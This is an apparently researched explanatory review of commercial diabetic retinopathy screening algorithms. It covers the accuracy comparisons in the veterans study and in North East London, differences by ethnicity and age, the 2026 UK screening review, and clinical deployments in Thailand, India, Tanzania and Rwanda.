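The IDx-DR trial counted only moderate or worse retinopathy as disease, while the veterans study also counted mild retinopathy. In a hypothetical sample of 100 eyes with mild disease and 100 with moderate or worse disease, software designed to refer moderate disease might flag 20 of the mild eyes and 87 of the others. Its sensitivity would be 87% by the trial's definition and 54% (107 of 200) by the veterans study's definition. If some companies had set their thresholds for moderate disease, this could account for much of the low sensitivity in the veterans study.

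Wisconsin readers set the reference standard for the IDx-DR trial by majority vote, using wider photographs than the software had. The main veterans analysis instead relied on routine VA grades, which were often wrong when compared with the arbitrated grades. The next table applies the VA readers' measured accuracy to 1,000 hypothetical eyes, 250 of which have retinopathy.

| | Retinopathy by arbitration | No retinopathy by arbitration | Total |
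|---|---|---|---|
| VA reader found retinopathy | 206 | 117 | 323 |
| VA reader found none | 44 | 633 | 677 |
| Total | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

A perfect algorithm would flag exactly the 250 diseased eyes. Scored against the VA readers' grades, it would have a sensitivity of only 64% (206 of 323) and a specificity of about 93%. Errors in the routine grades can therefore explain much of the low sensitivity, but they can't explain specificities of 60% to 84%, which must mostly reflect real false alarms or photographs that the algorithms handled badly.

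In the IDx-DR trial, the software alerted staff immediately when a photograph was too poor to grade, and they could take another or dilate the patient's pupils with drops. Staff used only one camera model, which IDx had chosen. In the veterans study, Lee's team ran the algorithms on stored photographs, so nobody could retake the poor ones.

The IDx-DR trial excluded people with symptoms or earlier eye treatment, and recruited extra people with high blood sugar. Lee's team studied patients from a routine programme, but warns that veterans may not represent the general population.

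A company runs an authorisation trial when it believes its system is ready, and a system that fails does not appear on the FDA's list of authorised devices. The published results of the veterans study do include weak algorithms, but without their makers' names. Anonymity may have made companies more willing to take part. But a hospital choosing software can't use the results to avoid the algorithm that missed a quarter of severe cases, and the algorithm's maker faces little public pressure to improve it.

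### Newer results for the same products

Both studies tested software that companies have since revised. The FDA cleared version 2.3 of IDx-DR in 2022 and version 2.2.0 of EyeArt in 2023. IDx-DR is now called LumineticsCore.

*Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* reports that EyeArt's sensitivity for referable retinopathy was 95.7% on 30,405 English screening visits, though its specificity was only 54.0%. That sensitivity is close to the company's American result.

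IDx-DR's sensitivity depended heavily on the grading scale in the Hoorn study and, at the German centre, on how the researchers counted people without a result.

*Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest figures for AEYE-DS, from three trials with more than 1,200 patients. Most of the researchers work for AEYE Health, which makes AEYE-DS. The accuracy figures for iPredict-DR also come from its maker's trial.

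Software that works without a specialist can find more disease, even with 87% sensitivity, than a better examination that most patients never attend. Retinal Physician describes a randomised trial in young people with diabetes, in which everyone offered AI screening on the spot completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye care provider. However, patients the software flags still have to see a specialist, and the FDA authorisations cover only adults.

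## Eight commercial systems in North East London

Ting and colleagues (2017) tested a network on ten external datasets and measured AUCs for referable DR from 0.889 to 0.983. The datasets came from different populations, but their cameras and graders probably differed too, so the range doesn't show how much differences between patients affected the AUC. Burlina and colleagues (2021) looked at pigment more directly and found lower accuracy on darker retinas.

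Earlier comparisons of commercial systems were too small to show whether the products on sale have this problem, and Lee's team withheld the makers' names in the veterans study. In *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (2025), Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues ran eight named systems on photographs from 202,886 screening visits in North East London. About 39% of the visits were by South Asian people, 32% by White people and 17% by Black people, and the area is among the most deprived in the UK.

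### How the comparison worked

The team invited 25 companies whose software had European approval as a medical device, or might soon have it, and eight took part. The photographs came from consecutive visits in 2021 and 2022. The set had about 1.2 million images of 126,365 people, with a median of six images per visit. Staff had dilated the patients' pupils and used several models of camera.

The screening programme removed names from the images and copied the images to a secure computing environment, where the software ran. The programme kept the human grades separately, and no company saw them. None of the companies had trained its software on these images.

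The software sorted each visit into "some retinopathy" or "none". If it failed to run or could not assess the photographs, the team counted the visit as positive, because a person would have to look at the photographs. The reference standard was the final human grade of the worse eye, after up to three people had graded the photographs. "Referable" meant the English grades R2 (pre-proliferative disease), R3 (proliferative disease) or M1 (maculopathy).

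The software was therefore meant to detect any retinopathy, while the main analysis counted only referable disease as positive. If a system correctly detected a few microaneurysms far from the macula, that visit counted as a false positive. This makes the systems look worse than they are at recognising disease, but it fits the team's intended use, in which software clears the visits with no retinopathy and human graders review the rest.

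### Accuracy by grade

Of the 201,438 visits with complete grades, 24,479 (12%) had referable disease. The table gives the share of visits that each system flagged, by final human grade.

| System | All referable | Mild with maculopathy (R1M1) | Pre-proliferative (R2) | Proliferative (R3) | No disease seen (false positives) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 98.3% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 61.4% |
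| EyeArt 3.0.0 | 98.2% | 97.8% | 99.8% | 99.4% | 26.4% |
| EyeCheckup | 95.8% | 94.8% | 99.6% | 97.5% | 50.6% |
| OphtAI 2.3 | 89.8% | 87.3% | 98.5% | 95.8% | 13.2% |
| DRISTi 2.0 | 87.2% | 83.7% | 98.0% | 98.7% | 38.9% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 83.5% | 98.9% | 97.1% | 8.6% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 79.9% | 98.4% | 96.8% | 4.3% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 79.5% | 96.7% | 97.7% | 18.2% |

All eight systems detected at least 95% of pre-proliferative and proliferative cases. They differed widely on mild retinopathy with maculopathy, which made up 76% of referable visits and so largely determines overall sensitivity.

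Maculopathy may be harder for software partly because English graders also use letter-chart results, which the software did not have. As a simple remedy, Rudnicka's team tested flagging everyone who read 6/12 or worse, in addition to everyone the software flagged.

With MONA, this raised sensitivity from 84.2% to 88.1%. It caught about 950 more referable cases but sent about 24,800 more visits to human graders, or 26 for each extra case. Three quarters of the cases that MONA had missed were still missed. Those patients had visual acuity better than 6/12, so the letter-chart rule cannot explain why the software missed them.

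Most of the missed cases were not emergencies. Among people with referable disease and good eyesight whom the software graded as negative, the programme had referred 5 to 24 to hospital urgently for retinopathy, depending on the system, and another 6 to 56 non-urgently. Most of the others were due for new photographs within one to six months. If the programme had relied on the software, they would have waited a year, or two years if their previous result was also negative.

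### Fewer visits to grade or fewer missed cases

A system that flags more visits will usually miss less disease. The table lists the systems by how many visits they flagged. The numbers of missed cases are estimates from the published percentages.

| System | Visits flagged | Share of all visits | Referable cases missed | Proliferative cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONA | 45,860 | 22.8% | 3,900 | 63 |
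| Remidio | 56,956 | 28.3% | 3,200 | 57 |
| Retmarker | 65,862 | 32.7% | 4,000 | 45 |
| OphtAI | 68,779 | 34.1% | 2,500 | 83 |
| EyeArt | 97,671 | 48.5% | 440 | 12 |
| DRISTi | 100,391 | 49.8% | 3,100 | 26 |
| EyeCheckup | 130,812 | 64.9% | 1,000 | 49 |
| NEC | 147,957 | 73.5% | 320 | 10 |

MONA would reduce the number of visits that humans have to grade by more than three quarters, but it would miss about 3,900 of the 24,479 cases. NEC would reduce the number by about a quarter and miss only about 320 cases.

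EyeArt lies between MONA and NEC. A programme that chose EyeArt over MONA would grade about 52,000 more visits and find about 3,400 more referable cases, or one for every 15 extra visits. Choosing NEC over EyeArt would add another 50,000 visits but find only about 120 more cases, or one for every 400.

Operating thresholds can account for some of the differences between systems, but not all. EyeArt and DRISTi flagged almost the same number of visits, but DRISTi missed seven times as many referable cases. EyeCheckup flagged more visits than EyeArt and also missed more cases. On these figures, a programme would have little reason to choose DRISTi or EyeCheckup. Six of the eight companies supplied a second threshold, meant for more severe disease. These thresholds lowered both the false positives and the sensitivity for referable disease, though some systems still caught nearly all the advanced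 cases.

Rudnicka and colleagues estimate that software could remove 26% to 77% of visits from human grading, but it would not necessarily reduce the work of second graders. Second graders currently see the visits with suspected retinopathy and a random tenth of the rest, roughly 83,000 visits in this dataset, counting the sets that go straight to senior staff. If EyeArt replaced the first graders, second graders would receive its flagged visits and a tenth of those it passed, about 108,000 visits. With NEC they would receive about 153,000, and with MONA about 61,000. The programme would no longer need the 201,438 first readings, but with EyeArt or NEC it would need more second graders, who are more experienced.

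### Photographs that people could not grade

The main sensitivity figures leave out 5,622 visits whose final human grade was "ungradable". If a system passes one of these visits, the patient gets a normal result instead of a slit-lamp examination, even though no grader could see the retina properly.

When the team counted ungradable visits as ones the software should flag, the systems' sensitivities fell from 83.7–98.7% to 75.2–97.8%. The difference implies that EyeArt flagged about 96% of the ungradable visits, NEC 84%, Remidio 51% and MONA 36%. MONA did not flag about 3,600 of them, nearly as many as the referable cases it missed. Some of these photographs may have been clear enough for software to grade, but nobody can check that from the grades.

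Ungradable visits are most common among older people. In the study's *Supplementary appendix* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and Chambers, 2025), people aged 75 and over account for 17% of all visits but 41% of the ungradable ones.

### Differences between ethnic groups

For pre-proliferative and proliferative disease, each system's sensitivity usually varied by less than two percentage points between groups. Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that the systems showed no systematic bias by ethnicity, sex or deprivation at these grades. The appendix has at least one exception, where DRISTi flagged 97% of White patients with pre-proliferative disease and no maculopathy but only 86% of Black patients, though the figure for Black patients is based on 161 visits.

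The gaps are wider for referable disease as a whole because of the cases with mild retinopathy and maculopathy. In the next table, false positives are flagged visits by people without referable disease, so they include correct detections of mild retinopathy. This hardly affects the comparison, because mild retinopathy was about equally common in the three groups.

| System | Sensitivity: White | Black | South Asian | False positives: White | Black | South Asian |
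|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 99.1% | 98.2% | 98.6% | 70.5% | 69.3% | 68.9% |
| EyeArt | 97.8% | 98.5% | 98.3% | 35.8% | 48.1% | 39.7% |
| EyeCheckup | 96.4% | 94.2% | 96.1% | 62.4% | 56.7% | 60.3% |
| OphtAI | 92.4% | 87.4% | 89.3% | 25.2% | 26.7% | 25.5% |
| DRISTi | 91.0% | 83.9% | 86.4% | 54.4% | 37.8% | 38.5% |
| Remidio | 87.8% | 85.3% | 87.1% | 17.2% | 21.8% | 19.7% |
| MONA | 82.5% | 84.0% | 84.6% | 10.0% | 16.3% | 15.1% |
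| Retmarker | 87.6% | 80.3% | 82.8% | 32.5% | 23.6% | 19.4% |

DRISTi and Retmarker flagged Black patients less often than White patients, whether or not they had referable disease. A network that gives one group lower scores and applies the same threshold to everyone would produce this pattern. EyeArt showed the opposite tendency, with many more false positives and slightly higher sensitivity among Black patients. OphtAI's false positives were about the same in all three groups, but it missed 13% of referable cases among Black patients and 8% among White patients. Using a different threshold for each group would not remove that gap without adding false positives.

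Age explains part of the difference in false positives. White patients averaged 64 years and South Asian patients 58, and the systems flag older people more. If DRISTi's false positives depended on age alone, the rates would be roughly 48% for White, 45% for Black and 41% for South Asian patients. The actual gaps are much wider, so something else is involved, perhaps pigment.

The gaps in sensitivity matter more to patients than the gaps in false positives, which at this first step mainly cost graders time.

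### Differences between age groups

| System | Sensitivity: age 30–44 | Age 75 and over | False positives: age 30–44 | Age 75 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 99.0% | 97.9% | 66.3% | 77.5% |
| EyeArt | 98.6% | 97.5% | 32.4% | 56.2% |
| EyeCheckup | 97.1% | 93.7% | 53.2% | 68.1% |
| OphtAI | 92.6% | 85.2% | 20.1% | 35.8% |
| DRISTi | 85.9% | 88.9% | 25.4% | 66.4% |
| Remidio | 89.7% | 82.2% | 13.5% | 28.3% |
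| MONA | 88.5% | 76.2% | 11.4% | 16.9% |
| Retmarker | 85.7% | 81.9% | 17.3% | 40.4% |

Most systems had both lower sensitivity and lower specificity in the oldest patients, so changing the threshold cannot fix the problem. The cause is probably poorer photographs. Among people aged 75 and over, MONA missed almost a quarter of referable cases when ungradable visits were excluded, and its sensitivity was 59% when they were included.

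Human graders also do worse on older people's eyes. Rudnicka's team checked eight years of records from North East and South East London, looking at people whose final grade was active proliferative disease. The first graders to assess them had marked 99% of those under 30 as referable, but only 92% of those aged 75 and over.

### A reference standard that favours first graders

Most normal grades in the English programme come from the first grader alone, and Rudnicka and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the comparison in favour of first graders.

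The size of the bias depends on what is measured. Earlier research cited in the study found that human graders miss 2–4% of referable cases. Suppose that 25,000 visits truly have referable disease and first graders call 750 of them (3%) normal. The random check finds 75 of these, and the other 675 enter the records as healthy. The records show 24,325 referable visits, of which the first graders missed 75, so their sensitivity appears to be 99.7% instead of 97%. If software correctly flags the other 675 visits, they count as false positives.

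Those extra false positives would add only about half a percentage point to a system's false positive rate among the 131,669 visits where graders saw no disease. Missed mild retinopathy matters more, because the same research found that graders miss 11% of it, which in this dataset would put about 4,400 diseased visits among the "healthy" ones. Flagging them all would add 3.3 points to a system's false positive rate. That is a small part of NEC's 61.4%, but missed microaneurysms could account for a good share of MONA's 4.3%.

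When marking a case as referable counts as detecting it, first graders detected 95.4% of pre-proliferative cases and 95.8% of proliferative cases. All eight systems matched or beat those figures, and Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that the systems did at least as well as first graders on advanced disease.

However, the software's result counts as correct if it flags any retinopathy. By that looser test, first graders caught 99.4% of the pre-proliferative cases and 98.4% of the proliferative ones, and only EyeArt and NEC matched them on both. The looser test is arguably fairer, since another reader reviews any case in which a first grader records retinopathy. But the reference standard inflates the first graders' figures, so a small shortfall by the software may not be real.

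English quality standards for human graders require a sensitivity above 85% and a specificity above 80% for referable disease. Only Remidio met both, with 87.0% and 80.9%. EyeArt and NEC found far more disease but failed on specificity. The specificity standard protects hospitals from needless referrals, so it is probably the wrong test for software that only sends photographs to another grader.

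### One region and eight willing companies

All the photographs came from one screening programme. First-level graders in South East London performed about the same on active proliferative disease as those in North East London (96.7% against 96.3%), but this comparison doesn't show how the software would perform elsewhere.

Heydon, Egan and colleagues had earlier tested EyeArt across regions in *Prospective evaluation of an artificial intelligence-enabled algorithm for automated diabetic retinopathy screening* (2021). They ran version 2.1 on the 30,405 English visits mentioned earlier, which came from North East London, South East London and Gloucestershire. In Gloucestershire, where 67% of the patients were White and 1% were Black, EyeArt flagged 29% of the visits without disease, compared with 32% in North East London and 35% in South East London. It flagged 84% of the visits with mild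 retinopathy without maculopathy in Gloucestershire and 92–93% in London. The system seems to transfer reasonably well between regions of England, although the patients, cameras and graders all differed between the three places.

It also flagged all 462 visits with pre-proliferative or proliferative disease. Only 172 of those were proliferative, so the true sensitivity for that grade could have been as low as about 98%. In the newer study, which had 1,978 proliferative cases, version 3.0.0 missed about 12. Rudnicka's team had planned for about 200,000 visits to get a similarly precise estimate for proliferative disease in each of the three main ethnic groups.

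Companies chose whether to take part, and 17 did not, including Google and the makers of IDx-DR and RetCAD. According to the appendix, some withdrew because they were not confident that their software would do well on the London photographs, some because they could not deliver it in time, and some because it does not report on retinopathy specifically. The eight that remained may have trained their software on similar patients, so a screening programme should not assume that other companies' software is as good.

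### The UK review of 2026

In 2024 the UK National Screening Committee received a proposal to replace the first human grader with software in England. The committee had rejected the idea in 2021 for lack of evidence. A new review, dated March 2026, assesses the proposal against the committee's standing criteria.

| Question | Verdict | Evidence found |
|---|---|---|
| Is the test accurate, with an agreed cutoff? | Met for some systems | 72 articles, 7 examined closely |
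| Does a programme that uses the software work as well for patients and staff? | Not met | 11 articles, 5 examined closely |
| Is it good value for money? | Not met | No eligible UK study since 2020 |

The reviewers relied heavily on the London comparison to assess accuracy. They judged that EyeArt, EyeCheckup and NEC were about as sensitive as first graders for referable disease, including within each ethnic and age group, and that the other five systems were not. Their fairness test covered only sensitivity, so EyeArt passed even though, among patients without referable disease, it flagged 48% of Black patients and 36% of White patients.

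All three systems had a lower specificity than human graders. The reviewers suggest that such software may be better suited to filtering visits before the first grader than to replacing that grader. If it replaced the first grader, every false alarm would go to a second grader, and nobody knows how second graders would behave if far more of their cases were normal. Replacement may therefore be riskier, although Heydon and colleagues report that their group's earlier analysis found it more cost-effective than adding a filter.

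The reviewers found little evidence on the second question and no randomised trials. Four studies from Spain and the United States compared clinics before and after they introduced software, using measures such as how many people were screened or attended a follow-up. None measured loss of sight or quality of life, and none took place in an organised national programme like the English one. Rudnicka and colleagues cite their own earlier estimate that the NHS could save £8–10 million a year on about two million screenings, but that estimate was based on older software.

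The reviewers nevertheless concluded that the accuracy evidence is strong enough for an in-service evaluation, a trial within the working screening programme. Tests on stored photographs cannot show how the people who do the second grading respond to the software, whether final grades change or what the system costs to run. The reviewers want separate results for each screening centre and for each age, sex and ethnic group, and continued monitoring afterwards because companies keep updating their products.

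They also suggest that people should at first check more than the usual tenth of the visits that the software passes. In London, EyeArt passed about 104,000 visits, of which about 440 had referable disease. A random tenth would contain about 44 of those cases over two years, spread across all grades and patient groups, which is too few to quickly reveal a problem with one camera or one ethnic group.

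The committee held a public consultation on the review from May to 3 August 2026. When the consultation closed, the committee still did not recommend automated grading and planned to consider the responses before updating its advice. Web and news searches in early December 2026 found no announcement of a decision.

### Scotland's automated first grader

Scotland has used the automated system iGradingM for first grading since 2011 (UK National Screening Committee, *Major programme modification*, 2021). Portugal also uses automated first grading.

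iGradingM sorts each set of photographs into "no retinopathy", "some retinopathy" or "ungradable". People with no retinopathy go back to routine screening. A human grader looks at all the other sets and passes on those that are abnormal or ungradable to a second grader, who sends anything beyond mild retinopathy, or any maculopathy, to a third. The software therefore acts as a filter in front of three levels of human grading, which is the more cautious of the two roles that the reviewers propose for England.

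Scotland's experience shows that a national programme can run this way for years, but its accuracy figures would not apply in England, where staff take two photographs per eye instead of one and give everyone eye drops.

The review also describes a 2024 study in which Fleming and colleagues compared iGradingM with Scottish human graders on 744 images from the programme's quality tests. A panel of seven to nine ophthalmologists set the reference grades by majority. The human graders found 95.8% of the images with any retinopathy. iGradingM found fewer on its own. It also found fewer when combined with the later human graders, because they never see the sets that the software passes. The organisers had chosen difficult images, and 91% showed retinopathy, so the study gives little information about how many people the software misses in ordinary screening. Fleming's team also tested a newer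 deep learning grader, but the reviewers excluded those results because the system was not on sale.

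## Use in clinics in Thailand, India and Tanzania

The London comparison ran software on stored photographs, so its errors affected no patients. In Thailand, India and Tanzania, health workers have used such software during screening and acted on the results. Researchers there could measure what a test on stored photographs leaves out, such as how many pictures the software rejects on a busy day and how many patients later see a specialist.

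### Thailand: eleven clinics and the pictures the system refused

Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only about 200 retina specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). The health ministry wants to screen 60% of people with diabetes every year. Nurses photographed patients' eyes at check-ups and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. Google Health equipped eleven clinics with a system, trained on photographs that ophthalmologists had graded, that could in principle give a result in under ten minutes.

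Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses who used the system in these clinics. Google had set the software to reject photographs below a quality threshold to avoid unreliable grades. The nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the software rejected more than a fifth of their images.

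The share of patients affected may have been larger than the share of pictures that failed. If a clinic takes one picture of each eye and 20% of the pictures fail, the share of patients with at least one failed picture is 20% when both pictures always fail together and 36% when they fail independently.

When the software rejected a patient's picture, the clinic told the patient to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. This was hard for people who had no car or could not easily leave work. Nurses were frustrated when they could see no disease in a rejected picture and thought the trip unnecessary. Some spent time retaking or editing pictures so that the software would accept them.

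Referring people without a result is still the cautious choice, because such people had disease more often than others at the German diabetes centre. But about three in four of them did not have it, so most of these referrals would probably find nothing that needed a specialist. Taking a better picture on the day is a better solution. Duggal's team in northern India greatly reduced the number of ungradable pictures by using dark rooms and better equipment, so the Thai clinics could probably have avoided many of their rejections.

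Slow internet connections also delayed screening, because the software ran on remote servers and each picture had to be uploaded before the nurse could see a result. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since six in the morning and that the clinic screened only ten of them in its first two hours.

The system did help where conditions were good. Beede's team met a nurse who had screened 1,000 patients alone and found the tool a great help. Patients cared less about whether a person or a computer read their pictures than about how the visit went. The team worked with local staff on new procedures, such as training nurses to judge borderline cases themselves. Letting nurses overrule the software would save patients journeys, but when the software rejects a photograph as too dark to grade, a nurse may also miss disease in it.

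Google employees led this study of a Google product, which makes its unflattering findings more credible. The study did not measure the system's accuracy in the clinics. Its findings about nurses' frustrations come from observation and interviews, so they can't show how common each problem was.

### Thailand: accuracy on patients as they arrived

Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, measured the accuracy of a deep learning system at nine primary care sites in Thailand's national programme between December 2018 and March 2020. They included 7,651 adults due for screening. They excluded people already diagnosed with macular oedema or with severe or proliferative retinopathy, people who had had retinal laser treatment or surgery, and people whose eyes could not be photographed at all.

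The software gave each patient a result and a referral recommendation during the visit. As a safety measure, a regional retina specialist also read every image (over-reading). The team then compared how well the software and these specialists detected vision-threatening DR, using a reference standard that other retina specialists had set by adjudication.

| Measure | Google's system | Regional specialists |
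|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | 91.4% (87.1–95.0%) | 84.8% (79.4–90.0%) |
| Specificity (95% confidence interval) | 95.4% (94.1–96.7%) | 95.5% (94.1–96.7%) |
| Positive predictive value | 79.2% | 75.6% |
| Negative predictive value | 95.5% | 92.4% |

The width of the confidence intervals suggests that the adjudicators graded a sample of roughly 1,200 patients, about 200 of them with vision-threatening disease. The gap in sensitivity therefore corresponds to about 13 patients. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in about one in 40 studies.

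The sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value are consistent with a group in which about 16% of people have vision-threatening disease. In such a group, the software would miss 14 of every 160 cases, and about 98% of its negative results would be correct. The published figure for correct negative results is 95.5%, so it may have been calculated on a different basis.

Over-reading protected patients while the system was new, but specialists still had to read every picture, so the software shortened patients' waits without saving specialists any reading time. To save that time as well, a health service would have to stop over-reading and would then miss any cases that only the specialists caught. The number of such cases depends on how often the software and the specialists missed the same ones. If their errors were independent, the two together would miss only about 1% of cases.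 The real share is probably higher, because faint lesions and blurred pictures are hard for both.

The clinics referred 2,412 people (31.5%), far more than had vision-threatening disease. If the graded sample was typical, the software would have flagged about 1,400 people for vision-threatening disease. The other 1,000 or so must have gone to a specialist for milder retinopathy, ungradable pictures or poor eyesight. A hospital that planned appointments from the 95% specificity alone would expect far too few patients.

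All the patients received the software's result, so the study has no comparison group and can't show whether more people received treatment than before. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues conclude that programmes must take workflows and local conditions into account. *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy* (2022), a comment in the same journal, lists slow connections, missing electronic records, and problems with operators and cameras, and finds no validated solutions to any of them. According to Chen and Chen, Thai staff also had to build a way to track patients with vision-threatening disease because the clinics' existing procedures were not digital.

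### India: checking the system after years of use

After a study ends, clinics keep using the software while staff change, cameras age and the software is updated. Brant and colleagues (2025) had a sample of patients' photographs graded again to evaluate Google's system after years of routine use in India. The system had originally been trained partly on photographs from three Indian eye hospitals.

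Ahmed (2026), in *Real-World Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, reviewed 30 accuracy studies and described the Indian study as showing strong performance in a real-world setting. Ahmed rated it at low risk of bias on every criterion, but that rating is a weak guide because one reviewer did all the assessments and 26 of the 30 studies received the same rating. These 26 include the veterans study by Lee's team, whose main analysis relied on routine grades that were often wrong.

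How a programme chooses patients for regrading determines what it can learn. The table shows a hypothetical programme that has screened 100,000 people using software with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity for severe disease.

| | Severe disease | No severe disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3,800 | 4,800 | 8,600 |
| Passed | 200 | 91,200 | 91,400 |
| Total | 4,000 | 96,000 | 100,000 |

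Hospitals see the flagged patients anyway, so the programme will soon learn that about 44% of them have severe disease, but it will not learn about the 200 people with severe disease whom the software passed. To estimate sensitivity, graders have to check a random sample that includes passed patients. A random 1% contains about 40 people with severe disease, of whom the software missed about two. That gives a sensitivity of 95%, with an interval from about 83% to 99%.

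Comparing sites is even harder because each may have few patients with severe disease. Suppose graders check 5,000 patients from 40 clinics, including five with severe disease from each clinic. Even if the software's sensitivity is 95% everywhere, it will by chance miss two or more of the five at about one clinic, where its measured sensitivity will be 60% or lower. A programme should regrade more patients from such a clinic before blaming the camera or the staff.

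Clinics can detect some problems without graders. If a clinic screens 400 people a month and the software normally flags 8% of them, it will usually flag between about 21 and 43 people. A month with 60 suggests that something has changed, perhaps dust on the lens. Clinics can track the share of rejected pictures in the same way, which would have exposed the lighting problem in the Thai clinics within days.

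A trial can't detect such changes because it covers a limited period and a few chosen sites, often with one locked version of the software. Routine monitoring can also show changes in the patients. The first round of screening finds disease that has built up over years, and later rounds find less. If the share of people with severe disease falls from 4% to 2%, the positive predictive value in the example falls from 44% to 28%, even though the software is as accurate as before. Only the regraded sample can show whether a fall like this comes from a change in the patients or from worse software.

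Regrading the same photograph can't reveal disease outside the frame or behind a cataract, and it doesn't track patients after referral.

### Tanzania: choosing a system that works offline

Tanzania has 0.8 ophthalmologists per million people, against a global average of 31.7 (Cleland, Makupa and colleagues, 2024, *Implementing an artificial intelligence system into a diabetic eye screening programme*). A screening team had been visiting diabetes clinics in the Kilimanjaro region since 2010. It brought retinal photographs back to the referral hospital in Moshi, where a trainee ophthalmologist graded them. Patients usually got their results by text message or phone two to four weeks later, and only 42% of those referred went to the hospital. Many older and poorer patients have little access to a phone, and no postal service reaches everyone.

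Because Google's system had struggled with poor internet connections in Thailand, Cleland's team wanted software that ran offline on a laptop. Tanzanian law was another reason to grade images locally, because it forbids sending patients' images abroad without a formal agreement, and most companies grade images on servers in other countries. Some companies refuse to install their software on local machines because they fear someone will steal the code.

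The team also required American or European regulatory approval, a licence for use with the programme's Topcon camera, and published results from an African population. Only SELENA+, from the Singaporean company EyRIS, met every condition. In an earlier test in Zambia, it had a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 89% for referable DR. Installing it took two to three hours, and the programme's photographer learned to use it in under an hour. A few seconds after the photographer submits the pictures, the screen shows either "Referable" or "Non-referable".

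### The Tanzanian trial

*The Lancet Global Health* published the trial's results in October 2026. *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania* (Cleland, Bascaran and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial's design. Staff enrolled adults with diabetes who had not had an eye examination in the past year, dilated their pupils and took two photographs of each eye. They then used sealed envelopes to randomly assign each person to one of two pathways.

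| | AI-supported pathway | Usual pathway |
|---|---|---|
| Who graded the photographs | SELENA+, within seconds | A trainee ophthalmologist, usually within two to four weeks |
| How patients got the result | In person, at the screening visit | By phone |
| Counselling | A script about the disease, the referral and treatment | The same script |
| Attended the eye clinic within eight weeks | 35.9% | 18.2% |
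| Average time from screening to attendance | 10.9 days | 36.9 days |

The last two rows come from the International Centre for Eye Health's *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs*, which gives a total of 2,378 people from 24 hospitals. The percentages cover only people with referable disease. Two experienced graders from the English screening programme read every photograph without knowing the other grades, and a third settled disagreements. They counted pre-proliferative and proliferative disease, referable maculopathy and ungradable pictures as referable. Patients and screening staff inevitably knew which pathway a person was on, but the researcher who recorded attendance did not.

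The trial team had expected about 22.5% of people to have referable disease, or roughly 270 in each group. With those numbers, the gap of 17.7 percentage points has a margin of error of about seven points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Attendance was low in both groups, and in the usual pathway it was lower than the 42% the programme had recorded before. The 42% was a share of the people the programme had referred, while the trial's rates were shares of everyone with referable disease, including people whom the software or the trainee had wrongly passed and who therefore had no reason to attend.

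The share of the trial's gap that came from missed disease depends on how many true cases the trainees caught. Suppose the software flagged 92% of them. Then 39% of the people it flagged must have attended to give the overall 35.9%. If the trainees caught only 60% of the cases, 30% of the people they referred attended, and about half of the gap would come from missed disease and half from patients not following the advice. If the trainees also caught 92%, the whole gap would come from what happened after grading.

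The International Centre for Eye Health attributes the difference in attendance to patients in the AI pathway getting their result at once and being able to talk to a health worker face to face. The timing supports this explanation, because those who attended after AI screening did so 26 days earlier on average, close to the two to four weeks that the usual pathway needed to produce a result. The delay also left the usual group less time to attend. Someone who got a phone call after four weeks had only four weeks left before the researchers counted them as absent, and some may have come later.

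The trial tested the software together with in-person counselling, so it can't separate their effects. A trained grader giving immediate results in the clinic might do as well. Tanzania has few trained graders, which is the practical argument for the software.

### How accurate was the software in Kilimanjaro?

The same research centre tested SELENA+ and three other commercial systems on photographs of 689 people from the Kilimanjaro programme. The International Centre for Eye Health's *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (2026) reports the results. The study again used English graders as the reference standard and counted ungradable pictures as referable. This was a separate study, so its figures are only a guide to the software's accuracy in the trial.

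| System | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Medios (Remidio) | 93.7% | 70.3% |
| SELENA+ | 91.8% | 72.9% |
| MONA | 89.5% | 76.8% |
| OphtAI | 83.9% | 79.0% |

SELENA+ missed one of the 93 people with proliferative disease, and the others missed none. SELENA+'s specificity was 16 percentage points lower than in Zambia. One likely reason is that the referral thresholds differ, since software that flags moderate disease on the international scale will produce false alarms when judged against English graders.

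Remidio, MONA and OphtAI also took part in the London comparison. OphtAI was the most sensitive of the three in London but the least sensitive in Kilimanjaro, so a health ministry couldn't have predicted the Tanzanian ranking from the London one. However, the two studies treated ungradable pictures differently, and the companies may have supplied different software versions or thresholds.

At a sensitivity of 91.8% and a specificity of 72.9%, screening 1,000 people, 225 of whom have referable disease, would produce about 207 correct referrals and 210 false ones. About half of the patients sent to the hospital would not need to go, in a country with very few ophthalmologists. Getting the result on the spot probably persuades some of the people referred unnecessarily to make the journey too, and the trial's plan included counting them.

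The software also does not account for other eye diseases. Cleland and colleagues note that a human grader would usually refer a patient with signs of glaucoma, while SELENA+ does not if the patient has no referable retinopathy. Most of the patients are over 50, an age at which such diseases are common, so the team doubts that the programme can do without human graders entirely. During the trial, the trainees also read the pictures from the AI pathway. If a trainee found referable disease in a patient the software had not referred, a senior grader reviewed the case and the team contacted the patient if necessary.

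### Earlier trials in Rwanda and the United States

A trial in Rwanda had already tested whether a faster result brings more people to the eye clinic. Staff screened 827 people at four diabetes clinics between March and June 2021. The software flagged 275 of them, and the researchers randomised these people to hear the result immediately or to wait for a human grader. According to *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, 51.5% of those who heard immediately attended the eye clinic, compared with 39.6% of those who waited.

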